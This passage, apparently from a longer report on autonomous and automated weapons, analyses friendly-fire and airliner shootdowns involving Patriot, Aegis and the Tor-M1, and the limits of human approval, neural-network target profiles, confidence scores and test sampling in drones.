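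The standby rule, which was meant to give people more control, had added a condition for activating the weapon. Before the rule, a track that met the missile criteria was enough to cause a launch in automatic mode. Under the rule, a launcher also had to be ready. The false track had already met the missile criteria, so the director's order, ordinarily a preparatory step, made a launcher ready and triggered the launch.

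The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account, the official findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told the command centre, which labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

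Hawley's version explains more, and he had read the boards' reports and talked to the officer who led the Army's inquiry. But he published it fourteen years later, in a mostly personal history. If Hawley is right, the director misunderstood what would make the weapon fire. If Central Command is right, the director knew that missiles would be launched and was wrong only about the target.

Neither version settles how strong the second battery's report was as evidence. Suppose each battery produces a false missile track for one in every 1,000 aircraft it follows. If the errors are independent, both batteries will be wrong about the same aircraft only once in a million aircraft, and a second report is excellent evidence. If interference between the radars causes both errors, the second report adds almost no evidence. Operators who did not know that their radars could interfere with each other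 could not tell which case they were in.

An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers that unfair, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

### What the crews did not know

Only some of these causes were gaps in the operators' understanding.

| Cause | Was it a gap in the operators' understanding? |
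|---|---|
| Very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | The breadth was a design choice. Not knowing that friendly aircraft could match was a gap |
| Faulty IFF on the Tornado | No, and the aircrew could not see the fault either |
| No Mode 1 codes in the battery | No, though it made silence weaker evidence of an enemy |
| Missing communication links | Yes, about the surroundings, but training could not have filled it |
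| Weak rules of engagement | No, the crew followed them |
| Return procedures that ignored the Patriots | No, this was a planning failure |
| Training to fire early and trust the system | Yes |
| False track from radar interference | The fault itself was technical. Not knowing that such tracks occur was a gap |
| Order to bring launchers to ready | Yes, if Hawley's account is right |

The gap in the first row was avoidable, because the Army already had the information. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes mislabelled tracks. According to Hawley, the developers never fully fixed this, and the test results did not reach operator training or the written procedures. Ding, citing the defence analyst Paul Scharre, likewise reports that testers had seen that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the training did not cover this.

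Ding doubts that even experienced crews could have much reduced the risk to the Tornado, because the IFF problems left them little time and little information with which to overrule the computer. He puts more weight on how the Army bought the software. The Army fixed the requirements at the start and left most user testing to the end, when it was no longer practical to change the basic design.

His doubt fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed to know that a friendly aircraft coming in to land could look like an anti-radiation missile, and then to wait. They did not need to work out what was wrong with the aircraft's IFF. Waiting would still have been hard, because a real missile could have killed them. The same knowledge would have been more useful weeks earlier to whoever chose the criteria and the operating mode, because they did not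 have to decide within a minute.

### Two wrong engagements in eleven

Patriot batteries also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counts eight of the engagements as certain successes and the ninth as a probable one. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

Hawley counts eleven engagements by US Patriot units, nine correct and two wrong, an error rate of 18 per cent. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in twelve engagements, or 25 per cent. Ding's third incident is an attack by an American F-16 on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. The battery did not fire, so two in eleven is the better measure of Patriot's wrong strikes. The F-16 attack was also a misidentification, since the Defense Science Board says the aircraft fired on what was believed to be an enemy missile site.

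Patriot made ten engagements against targets it had labelled ballistic missiles, and nine were correct. Its only engagement of the war under the broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles was against the Tornado, which it had misidentified.

The figures also show that even a small error rate can do serious harm when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. In the earlier formula, C is 41,000, M is 9 and d is 1, and two wrong strikes imply a false-positive rate, f, of about one in 20,000 sorties. Even at that rate, 18 per cent of the engagements were wrong. To bring the share below 1 per cent with the same traffic, f would have to fall to about one in 450,000.

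These numbers are rough. Many sorties never came near a Patriot, while others passed several, and the Defense Science Board estimates that batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. There were also only eleven engagements, and if they were a random sample, the underlying share of errors could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 52 per cent.

The aircraft shot down were military, so the case is evidence about misidentification and not about attacks on civilians. Limiting Patriot's intended targets to missiles, which are military by nature, did not prevent the errors. The published reports do not give the classification criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether an airliner could also have met them.

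### Operators as a safeguard

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) describes control over an autonomous system as the operator's ability to predict what it will do, including when it will fail, and to correct its failures. He measures the danger by how much damage the system could do before someone steps in. On this view, requiring human approval before each strike is a natural fail-safe. Without it, a weapon could keep hitting the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

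Prediction failed in both shootdowns, although each ended with the loss of one aircraft and a change of procedure. The Tornado case counts against treating human approval as a fail-safe, because a human check adds little when it relies on the same evidence as the machine. The Ministry of Defence describes the launch as the crew's own decision, so a person did approve it. But that person had little evidence except the computer's label and the missing IFF reply, which was itself one of the reasons for the label.

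Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, found a similar weakness across air defence systems. They catalogued 28 systems and studied accidents in detail, including the Patriot shootdowns and the destruction of three airliners. They argue that as designers automated more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with a small but impossibly complex role. According to Bode and Watts, operators need to understand how the system picks targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice.

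The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not have enough of any of the three. But Bode and Watts chose accidents for their detailed cases, so their work cannot show how often operators catch an error in time. They support new international law on autonomous weapons and consider strict training necessary but not sufficient.

### Why drills were not enough

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry reports, interviewing people at the base and watching crews train.

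In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) found that the Army taught the air battle in much the same way as it taught soldiers to set up the equipment. Repetition works well for setting up a launcher, which is a fixed sequence of steps. An air battle has no fixed sequence, because what to do next depends on what has just appeared, and several courses of action may lead to the same result. They point out that a trainee could pass every separate task and still have no idea how to fight the battle as a whole.

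Drills also don't give supervisors a mental model of the system, which is what they need most. A mental model is an inner picture of how the system works that lets a person predict the effect of an action. People without one can follow instructions as long as everything goes normally. In Hawley's account, the order to ready the launchers shows what can happen when they cannot predict the effect. A director who understood automatic mode would have known that the batteries needed only a ready launcher to fire.

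Automation makes this worse. The Army automates a task because a computer does it better than a person, but still relies on a person to notice when the computer is wrong. That person has less practice than someone who does the task by hand, and has a harder judgement to make. The Army's inquiry board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

Hawley and his co-authors proposed a different kind of course. Trainers would first reassess what the job required, because Patriot's main task had changed from shooting down aircraft to stopping missiles. Crews would then practise in realistic scenarios, several for each skill, while an expert beside them explained why each decision was good or bad. They would finish when they reached a set level of skill, however long that took. The Defense Science Board also wanted confusing exercises with surprises.

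An exercise of this kind might show a trainee a missile symbol, no IFF reply and a track that passes close to a friendly air base. The trainee would have to say what else could produce that picture, what to check first and how long it is safe to wait. Hawley and colleagues warn that replaying the errors of 2003 would not be enough, because the next false track will probably have a different cause. Crews also should not learn to distrust the system altogether, since its label will be right most of the time and a crew that hesitates over every missile will eventually let one through.

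The team cites estimates that a novice needs 5,000 to 10,000 hours of practice to become an expert. Even the lower figure is about two years of full-time work, and Army postings tended to move people out of Patriot crews before they became proficient.

The diagnosis is convincing, partly because it came before the accidents. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) began as a paper Hawley drafted in 1992 to warn about the Army's reliance on the automatic mode. The evidence for the remedy is weaker, because the team based its proposals on general research into expertise and its own observation of Patriot units, and did not compare crews trained in the new way with crews trained in the old way.

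### What changed afterwards

In the quickest and most drastic change, made after the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles during the war, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so the restriction was never tested against one. Getting approval often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile, and Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The Air Force still held the authority to approve shots when he wrote in 2017.

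In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence was already acting on the inquiry board's recommendations and on others that the head of RAF Strike Command added after reviewing the board's work. The additions included an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. These two measures address the fault that stopped the Tornado's IFF from responding, without depending on a Patriot crew's judgement.

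The US Army rewrote the Patriot software and tried out a larger command post, so that two people in a van would no longer make the firing decision alone. It tested both in 2006, and according to Hawley, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required level of skill. The test therefore shows that the new software did not make up for poor preparation, but not what well-prepared crews could have done with it. Army evaluators concluded that the new version required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

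The content of training improved. By 2017 it included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews how to query the system about a label before accepting it. Hawley thinks the most important change may be the acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop course that Army researchers also built for less experienced launch crews. But the Army had not made training much longer, and people still left the crews too soon. In tests of new software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events departed from the script.

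The same confusion has since happened at sea with a different weapon system. In December 2024, a US Navy cruiser that had been facing Houthi missile attacks mistook one of the Navy's own F/A-18s for a missile and shot it down. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes a radio call during the engagement, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators found that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

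## The shootdowns of Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International Airlines 752

Missile crews mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in 1988 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020, killing all 466 people aboard the two airliners. In each case, people read their system's data on an aircraft, decided that it was hostile and fired. Neither weapon selected its target autonomously, so the cases test the idea that a human decision before each strike prevents misidentification.

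The crews misunderstood the current state of their systems, such as which aircraft a reading came from or which way the launcher was facing. The commander who does not know that civilian engines match a weapon's target profile makes a different mistake, because he misunderstands the activation conditions. An operator can fully understand a system's activation conditions and still be wrong about its current state, or the reverse.

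### The Vincennes

USS Vincennes was an American cruiser with Aegis, a combat system whose computers use long-range radar to track many objects at once. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran had recently moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared, and US commanders had warned of attacks around the 4 July holiday. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the events from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

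Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late. The ship's radar picked it up 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres) away. Standing orders required crews to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked a list of airline flights but did not conclude that the track was one of them.

The supervisor then queried the aircraft's IFF equipment. The airliner replied in Mode 3, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But the supervisor's display also showed a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and another operator labeled it as one on the large screen.

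The supervisor knew what the false reply's code meant but not which aircraft had sent it. Fogarty found a likely source. The supervisor's display picked up replies from a set distance, called the range gate, which did not move with an aircraft when an operator selected its track. The supervisor selected the airliner as it took off and left the gate at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the aircraft flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply.

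### The reassigned track number

The airliner's track number also changed. The Vincennes first reported it as 4474, while the frigate USS Sides reported it as 4131. Aegis correctly merged the two tracks under 4131. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 on the shared data link for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes then called up 4474 for five seconds, which would have shown him the wrong aircraft's data.

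Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but a person could still have used the old number. The distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and two of the Vincennes's crew remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the airliner, which was flying at about 385. The match could be a coincidence. The timeline gives only one reading for the distant aircraft, so it does not show whether that aircraft was descending.

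### Climbing or descending

The captain, Will Rogers, received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. The tactical information coordinator, who passed air-warfare information around the command centre, then began reporting that the airliner was descending and speeding up towards the ship. Three others supported his account, though they may not have reached that view independently.

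| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode 3 only | Mode 2, with a code linked to F-14s |
| Altitude at missile launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Vertical movement | Climbing steadily | Descending |
| Speed at missile launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Course | Inside its airway, about 3.4 nautical miles from the centre line | Veering into an attack position |

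Nobody fully explained the altitude reports. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that they face a fighter unconsciously distort the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have swapped range and altitude, or called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. Some of the discrepancy may have arisen only when operators later recalled the altitudes. One operator remembered 7,800 feet, which was the aircraft's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

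The display made the mistake harder to catch because the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on individual consoles. Even so, two readings of that number ten seconds apart would have shown that the airliner was climbing. In the last seconds before launch, it was gaining about 260 feet every ten seconds, while the coordinator was reporting a drop of 1,000 feet per mile, or about 1,070 feet every ten seconds at that speed.

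General George Crist, head of US Central Command, pointed out that the captain's adviser on air threats had the correct altitude on the console in front of him. The adviser had relied on his colleagues instead, and testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

### The decision to fire

Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers turned the firing key when the aircraft was about ten miles away, less than four minutes after he had first heard of the threat. Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later.

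Several people had to act before the missiles could be launched. One operator repeatedly pressed the wrong button while the system prompted him to select a weapon. The ship carried an autonomous weapon, a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, but the crew had set it to hold fire.

The senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might have held fire if he had relied only on Aegis. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered neither error critical. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have faced an unidentified aircraft that had come from a military airfield, was flying straight at them and was ignoring warnings.

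Crowe's argument is better as a defence of the captain than as an explanation of the shootdown. For example, the airliner's failure to answer the ship's warnings was weak evidence that it was hostile. Fogarty thought its pilots were probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency during the climb, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, also tracked the airliner. Their captain judged that it was not a threat because of its course, the lack of radar signals, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and past experience. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a regular airline flight and telling the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing this. The Sides had an easier decision because the aircraft was not heading for it, but the captain's assessment shows that people could read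 the same track correctly.

### Proposed changes to Aegis and its crews

To address both errors, Fogarty recommended that Aegis be able to show altitude on the large screens and that the range gate follow whichever track the operator selects. Crowe suggested adding an "ascending" or "descending" marker and separating vital data from the rest. The range gate change seems especially valuable because the operator would no longer have to remember where the gate was.

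They also proposed changes to procedure:

- A senior air-warfare officer should confirm any report, such as a descent, that changes the picture just before firing.
- The officer advising the captain on air threats should not also have to handle radio reports to headquarters.
- Live missile exercises should include drones that fly like airliners close to simulated attackers.
- IFF operators should learn the strengths and weaknesses of each display setting.

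Crist promised to correct the order to label every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the inquiry faulted one officer for not adequately checking what he told Rogers.

### The misaligned launcher near Tehran

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected a counterattack and put its air defences on high alert, but left the airspace over Tehran open. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had placed a Tor-M1, a Russian-made mobile missile launcher with its own radars, west of the city. Flight 752 had just left Tehran's international airport for Kyiv when the launcher's operator apparently mistook it for an incoming cruise missile.

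Iran's civil aviation investigators published a factual report in July 2020 and a final report in March 2021. They relied heavily on the military's account and treated its conduct as outside their remit. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, had its own team examine the evidence, including classified intelligence. The team's report, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021), also sets out Iran's version of events.

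| Local time | Event, according to Iran |
|---|---|
| 04:54 | The crew moves the launcher about 100 metres, and an alignment error follows |
| 06:07 | The launcher goes from standby to operation |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator starts analysing the track and classes it as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | He reports it to a coordination centre, but the message does not get through |
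| 06:14:39 | Without an answer, he fires |
| 06:15:09 | He fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

A launcher of this kind displays every object in the wrong direction if its setting for north is wrong. Iran put the error at 107 degrees in its first report and 105 in its last. Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, noted that the first report gave the airliner's false bearing as 52 degrees in the text and 56 on the map. These bearings make sense if they describe the direction of flight. Subtracting 107 degrees from 52 gives a true course of 305 degrees, or northwest, which is the way Flight 752 was heading. An airliner coming from an airport southeast of the launcher therefore appeared to be coming from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

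The investigators said this mistake "initiated a hazard chain", the German broadcaster DW reported. According to The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing*, they believed the operator would not have targeted the aircraft if any one of the errors had not occurred.

The same fault would be at least as dangerous in an autonomous weapon. Suppose a crew sets a launcher to automatically strike any fast object arriving from between 200 and 250 degrees, a sector facing Iraq. If its displayed directions are 105 degrees too high, it actually covers 95 to 145 degrees, which includes the southeast, where the airport lies. The operator could know every activation condition and still be wrong about which aircraft met them. Checking the target profile would not reveal the problem, because the fault is in the launcher's alignment.

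### Canada's objections

The Canadian team agreed that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target. It found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, and nothing to contradict Iran's statement that he fired without approval. But it did not accept that his errors were enough to explain the shootdown.

A misalignment changes an object's apparent direction but not its apparent speed or whether it appears to be climbing. The operator should therefore still have had signs that this was an airliner taking off and not a cruise missile. The team did not know how precisely that launcher displayed altitude, so it is uncertain how clearly he could see those signs. The team also could not establish whether the launcher had a working IFF system. Even if it did, Russian systems may query aircraft on a radio band that civilian transponders do not answer.

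The team also doubted Iran's account of the launcher's movements. Crews do not normally need to realign such a system after driving it 100 metres, and it did not seem credible that they would leave it on standby for more than an hour while expecting an attack.

The standby claim matters because four other airliners left the airport between 04:54 and the departure of Flight 752. If the radar was on, each would also have appeared to come from the wrong direction, and the launcher's commanders should have noticed the error when the operator reported them. If it was off, they had no such chance. Iran gave no evidence that the radar was off. The Canadian team concluded that the launcher was probably operating, but relied partly on secret information that outsiders cannot check.

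The team could not confirm that the operator tried to contact the coordination centre. If he did, the team considered overloaded communications a more likely cause of the failure than jamming, although an overload should have affected other launchers too. Iran's rules required approval before firing, so the operator should have held fire when he received no answer. According to Iran, he instead decided after 20 seconds without an answer that the object was a threat.

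Iran's one relevant safeguard was that the military had to clear each departure from the airport. It cleared Flight 752 at about 05:55, some 17 minutes before take-off, so someone in the military network knew that an airliner was about to leave. The team found no evidence that anyone had told the launcher's crew.

Iran said that it had acted on the findings, but the Government of Canada found no concrete description of what the military had changed. Canada's own analysis suggests several possible changes. Crews could mark civilian air lanes on older radar screens and check them with their commanders. Launchers near airports could have a data link or another means of recognising airliners, and commanders could provide backup communications. The simplest measures were to close the airspace or warn the airlines, neither of which depends on an operator's judgement in the final minute.

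### Can a human decision prevent misidentification?

These cases disprove the claim in its simple form. The Vincennes's computer had the correct altitude, but the crew reported the wrong one. Near Tehran, the launcher displayed the wrong direction and the operator did not notice. Automation bias may help explain the error near Tehran, but not the one on the Vincennes. That crew would have done better to trust the computer more, so a general instruction to be sceptical of the machine would not have helped them.

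The two disasters do not show how often human decisions fail, because both are cases in which those decisions failed. In the month before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, US forces in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Two of those challenges were to commercial aircraft, and neither led to a shootdown. Most of the 150 were probably not close calls, so they cannot provide a success rate either.

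A more careful defence of human control is that people can catch errors if they understand the system's state and have enough time. The experience of the captain of the Sides supports this, since he had Iran Air 655 on his radar and reached the right conclusion. Near Tehran, however, the operator fired 43 seconds after he began to analyse the track. He could not have been expected to diagnose the launcher's misalignment in that time, although he could have obeyed the rule to wait for approval.

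Some of the most useful checks take only seconds, such as reading an altitude twice. Others can be done long before an emergency. A crew can check its launcher's alignment by watching a known airliner leave a known runway. If the Canadian team is right that the radar was on, the crew that shot down Flight 752 had four chances to do this between 05:00 and 05:39, before the flight took off at 06:12.

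A person checking a target's identification needs evidence that does not come from the same mistaken reading, and a reason to look for it. Several people were reporting to the captain of the Vincennes, but most of what they told him rested on one stray signal and one colleague's reports. Requiring another person to approve the shot would have helped little unless that person had looked at the altitude.

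## Loitering munitions and drones that recognise targets by machine learning

An operator can state the trigger of the Harpy, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), in one sentence. It circles over an area, detects radar transmissions and dives onto a radar whose signal matches the types it is set to attack. IAI's brochure *HARPY NG* (2025) calls the Harpy a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". IAI also advertises that users can launch it without knowing the target's location, which helps against air defences whose crews keep moving their radars.

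The Harpy's sensor measures a radio signal, which cannot prove that a radar belongs to the enemy. A friendly or civilian radar that transmits in a similar way could match, and the sensor cannot detect an enemy radar that is switched off. A commander can identify many of the possible errors before launch, because an area contains far fewer radars than vehicles and a receiver can pick up the ones that are transmitting. The commander can then check whether each would match. The signal doesn't show who is next to the antenna, so the commander has to find that out some other way.

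In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen treats the Harpy as a typical weapon aimed at a class of targets in a broad area, and notes that the risk of false positives rises as the class becomes more general. The newer, smaller Mini Harpy has a wider target class. According to IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025), it adds a daylight and infrared camera to the radar sensor, can strike targets whether or not they transmit, and can search automatically for "stationary and moving targets of all types".

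A second sensor can make a weapon more or less selective, depending on whether both sensors must match a target or only one. Suppose the radar sensor alone would wrongly match one civilian object in 1,000, and the camera alone one in 50. If the weapon requires both to match, and their errors are independent, it wrongly strikes one object in 50,000. If either match is enough, it wrongly strikes about one in 48. An operator told only that the weapon has two sensors may assume that both must match. If the weapon can attack an object that transmits nothing, it must rely on its camera for that attack, so the operator needs to know which images count as a match.

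### How a learned profile works

Because nobody can write down a reliable rule for recognising a tank in a photograph, designers collect thousands of images and have people label the ones that show tanks. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, often millions of them, until the network gives high scores to the labelled tanks and low scores to everything else. Aboard the drone, the network scores each new camera image for every kind of object it was trained to recognise, and the software reports a match when a score passes a threshold.

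The target profile is then all the adjusted numbers plus the threshold. The numbers encode whatever features separated the two sets of training images. The designers did not choose those features, and none of the numbers has to correspond to a turret, a gun or a track.

This is why no one can list everything that will match. Even a grey picture 100 pixels wide and 100 high, with 256 shades, can take more forms than a 1 followed by 24,000 zeros. The network gives every one of them a score, and a million training images cover almost none of them. Engineers can check the score for any particular picture, but they can't check them all. Moyes, in his paper for Article 36, adds that the objects that cause false positives may have no resemblance to the target that a person could see. A sensible commander might guess that the system could mistake a bulldozer for a tank, but has no way to guess that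 it could also mistake a certain pattern of shadows on a barn roof for one.

Moyes would prohibit weapons whose conditions for applying force "cannot effectively be understood". A strict reading of that rule could exclude nearly every drone that recognises images with a neural network. But Moyes also holds that commanders need to know the practical consequences, not the sensor values. Allowing a learned profile if testers had mapped its behaviour well enough would be more consistent with that view. Whether testers can do so depends on how the network's errors arise.

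Networks commonly make errors because they have learned a feature that accompanies the target in the training images but is unrelated to it. Suppose 95 per cent of the tanks in a collection of images stand on bare earth and 95 per cent of the civilian vehicles stand on tarmac. A network that had learned only to tell earth from tarmac would be right 95 per cent of the time, both on the training images and on test images from the same collection. In a farming district where 60 per cent of civilian vehicles are on dirt tracks, it would mistake 60 per cent of them for tanks. Real networks usually combine relevant and irrelevant features, so they rarely fail this completely, but testing them on images from the same collection would not reveal a partial failure either.

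New surroundings can also cause errors, even when the network has learned sensible features. Snow, smoke, low sun, a steeper camera angle or a burnt-out lorry can produce images unlike any in training, and the network will still give each one a score. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told The New York Times that one Russian drone had been "trained in virtual reality". Simulation lets designers easily produce images from any angle and in any weather, but the network may then process images of real dirt, glare and damage for the first time during an attack.

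Schraagen expects this gap between demonstrations and real conditions to be especially wide in war. He draws an analogy with self-driving cars, which companies tested mostly in sunny parts of California and Arizona and which then struggled with unusual events on the road. Driverless taxis now run regularly in several American cities, so the analogy no longer supports his suggestion that such technology may never arrive. It still supports his point about testing, because the companies succeeded after long practice on the streets where the taxis now run, and an army can't practise for years on roads that its enemy holds.

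### Why a score of 0.95 does not mean 95 per cent

A network's scores usually run from 0 to 1, so they look like probabilities. But training rewards the network for separating tanks from other things, and it can do that well while giving scores that are far too confident. Engineers can correct this by checking the scores against known examples. A score of 0.95 is calibrated if 95 per cent of the images that receive it show tanks.

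A confidence score is calibrated only for the mix of objects on which the engineers checked it. If half of their images showed tanks, a score of 0.95 meant the odds were 19 to 1 that the object was a tank. In the field, those odds rise or fall in proportion to the ratio of tanks to other objects.

| Military to civilian vehicles in the area | Odds that an object scoring 0.95 is a tank | Probability |
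|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1, as in the check | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 to 10 | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| 1 to 100 | 0.19 to 1 | 16% |

The last row matches the busy area in the first section, with 20 military vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones. An operator there who reads "tank, 95%" on a screen is probably looking at a civilian vehicle, even though the camera works as designed. Software could correct the percentage if the operator supplied an estimate of the local traffic. Without that correction, operators would be better off seeing no percentage, because a false 95% can lead them to accept the identification without thinking, which training is meant to prevent.

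### What clean tests can prove

If no one can list everything the system would match, testers have to sample. They show the system many civilian vehicles and count the false positives. If the true false-positive rate is f and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no false positives in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives the highest rate that would still produce no false positives one time in twenty. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is about 3/n when f is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is the bound used in the first section.

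| Trials without a false positive | 95% upper bound on f | Wrong matches this allows among 2,000 civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 40 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

Three hundred trials without an error are compatible with about 20 wrong matches in the busy area, slightly more than the number of tanks the weapon is likely to hit there. The true error rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. A single false positive in those trials would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 per cent, or 32 vehicles.

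The arithmetic assumes independent trials, and military tests often break that assumption. If testers drive ten vehicles past the camera thirty times each, and the outcome depends mostly on the vehicle, the 300 passes provide evidence closer to that of ten trials, and the bound is about 26 per cent. A test team can also invalidate the result by adjusting the threshold until the false positives disappear and then reporting the same trials as free of false positives. The team needs new trials after every adjustment.

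The sample must also resemble the traffic where the army will use the weapon. If the system mistakes every milk tanker for a military fuel lorry, and milk tankers make up 0.5 per cent of local vehicles, a random sample of 300 vehicles has a 22 per cent chance of including none. The test would then look perfect, even though the area contained ten vehicles that the weapon was certain to strike. If the testers took no samples from dairy regions, no number of trials would reveal the problem.

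Testers can look for vehicles that the weapon mistakes for targets by trying everything that engineers, drivers and farmers think it might confuse with one. This finds failures faster than random sampling and gives operators specific warnings, such as one about milk tankers. It does not show how often the weapon misidentifies vehicles, because the testers have picked the hard cases. Operators also need the error rate from random sampling to estimate the errors that nobody predicted.

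### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first widely reported case of a possible autonomous drone attack on people was in Libya in 2020 and involved the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), which UN experts monitoring the conflict sent to the Security Council, describes the drone's use against fighters retreating from forces allied with the government in Tripoli.

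According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, the experts wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the fighters. The "or" leaves unclear which kind of weapon attacked, and "remotely engaged" could mean that a pilot controlled it from a screen. The experts also wrote that users had programmed the systems to attack without a data link, but a drone with that capability may still have had an operator that day. The experts did not say whether anyone was killed or injured.

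Libya may have been the first place where a drone picked out human targets by itself, but the public record does not establish it. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* points out that fighting and the pandemic kept the experts from visiting, so they relied mostly on testimony and social media. A witness on the ground sees the same thing whether a person or a computer is steering, so investigators would have needed recordings of the drone's radio traffic or access to its software to tell the difference.

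### Drones that follow a target chosen by a person

Much of the reporting on "AI drones" in Ukraine concerns a more limited function called target lock. A pilot flies the drone by video link, picks out an object and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the object and steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the link during the last part of the flight.

VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack near the village of Borysivka. A reconnaissance drone had seen signs of a Russian drone crew moving into abandoned warehouses. Jamming had already brought down two ordinary drones, so a Ukrainian pilot flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter with target lock. The navigator confirmed the building by comparing the camera image with a digital map, and the pilot flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost its link on the way down but still hit the outer wall. According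 to its manufacturer, the Bumblebee had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025.

In such an attack, the software does not need to recognise a drone crew or a warehouse. If the building had sheltered a family, the mistake would have been the attacking crew's, based on bad intelligence or a hurried look. The operator mainly has to know how well the lock holds and what happens when it fails. Experts interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describe automatic reacquisition, in which the software finds a lost target again. Suppose a marked army lorry passes behind trees and a civilian lorry comes out on the other side. If the software locks onto the civilian lorry, it has in effect selected a new target, although the pilot's original choice was sound. A pilot who knows this can avoid using the lock on a busy road.

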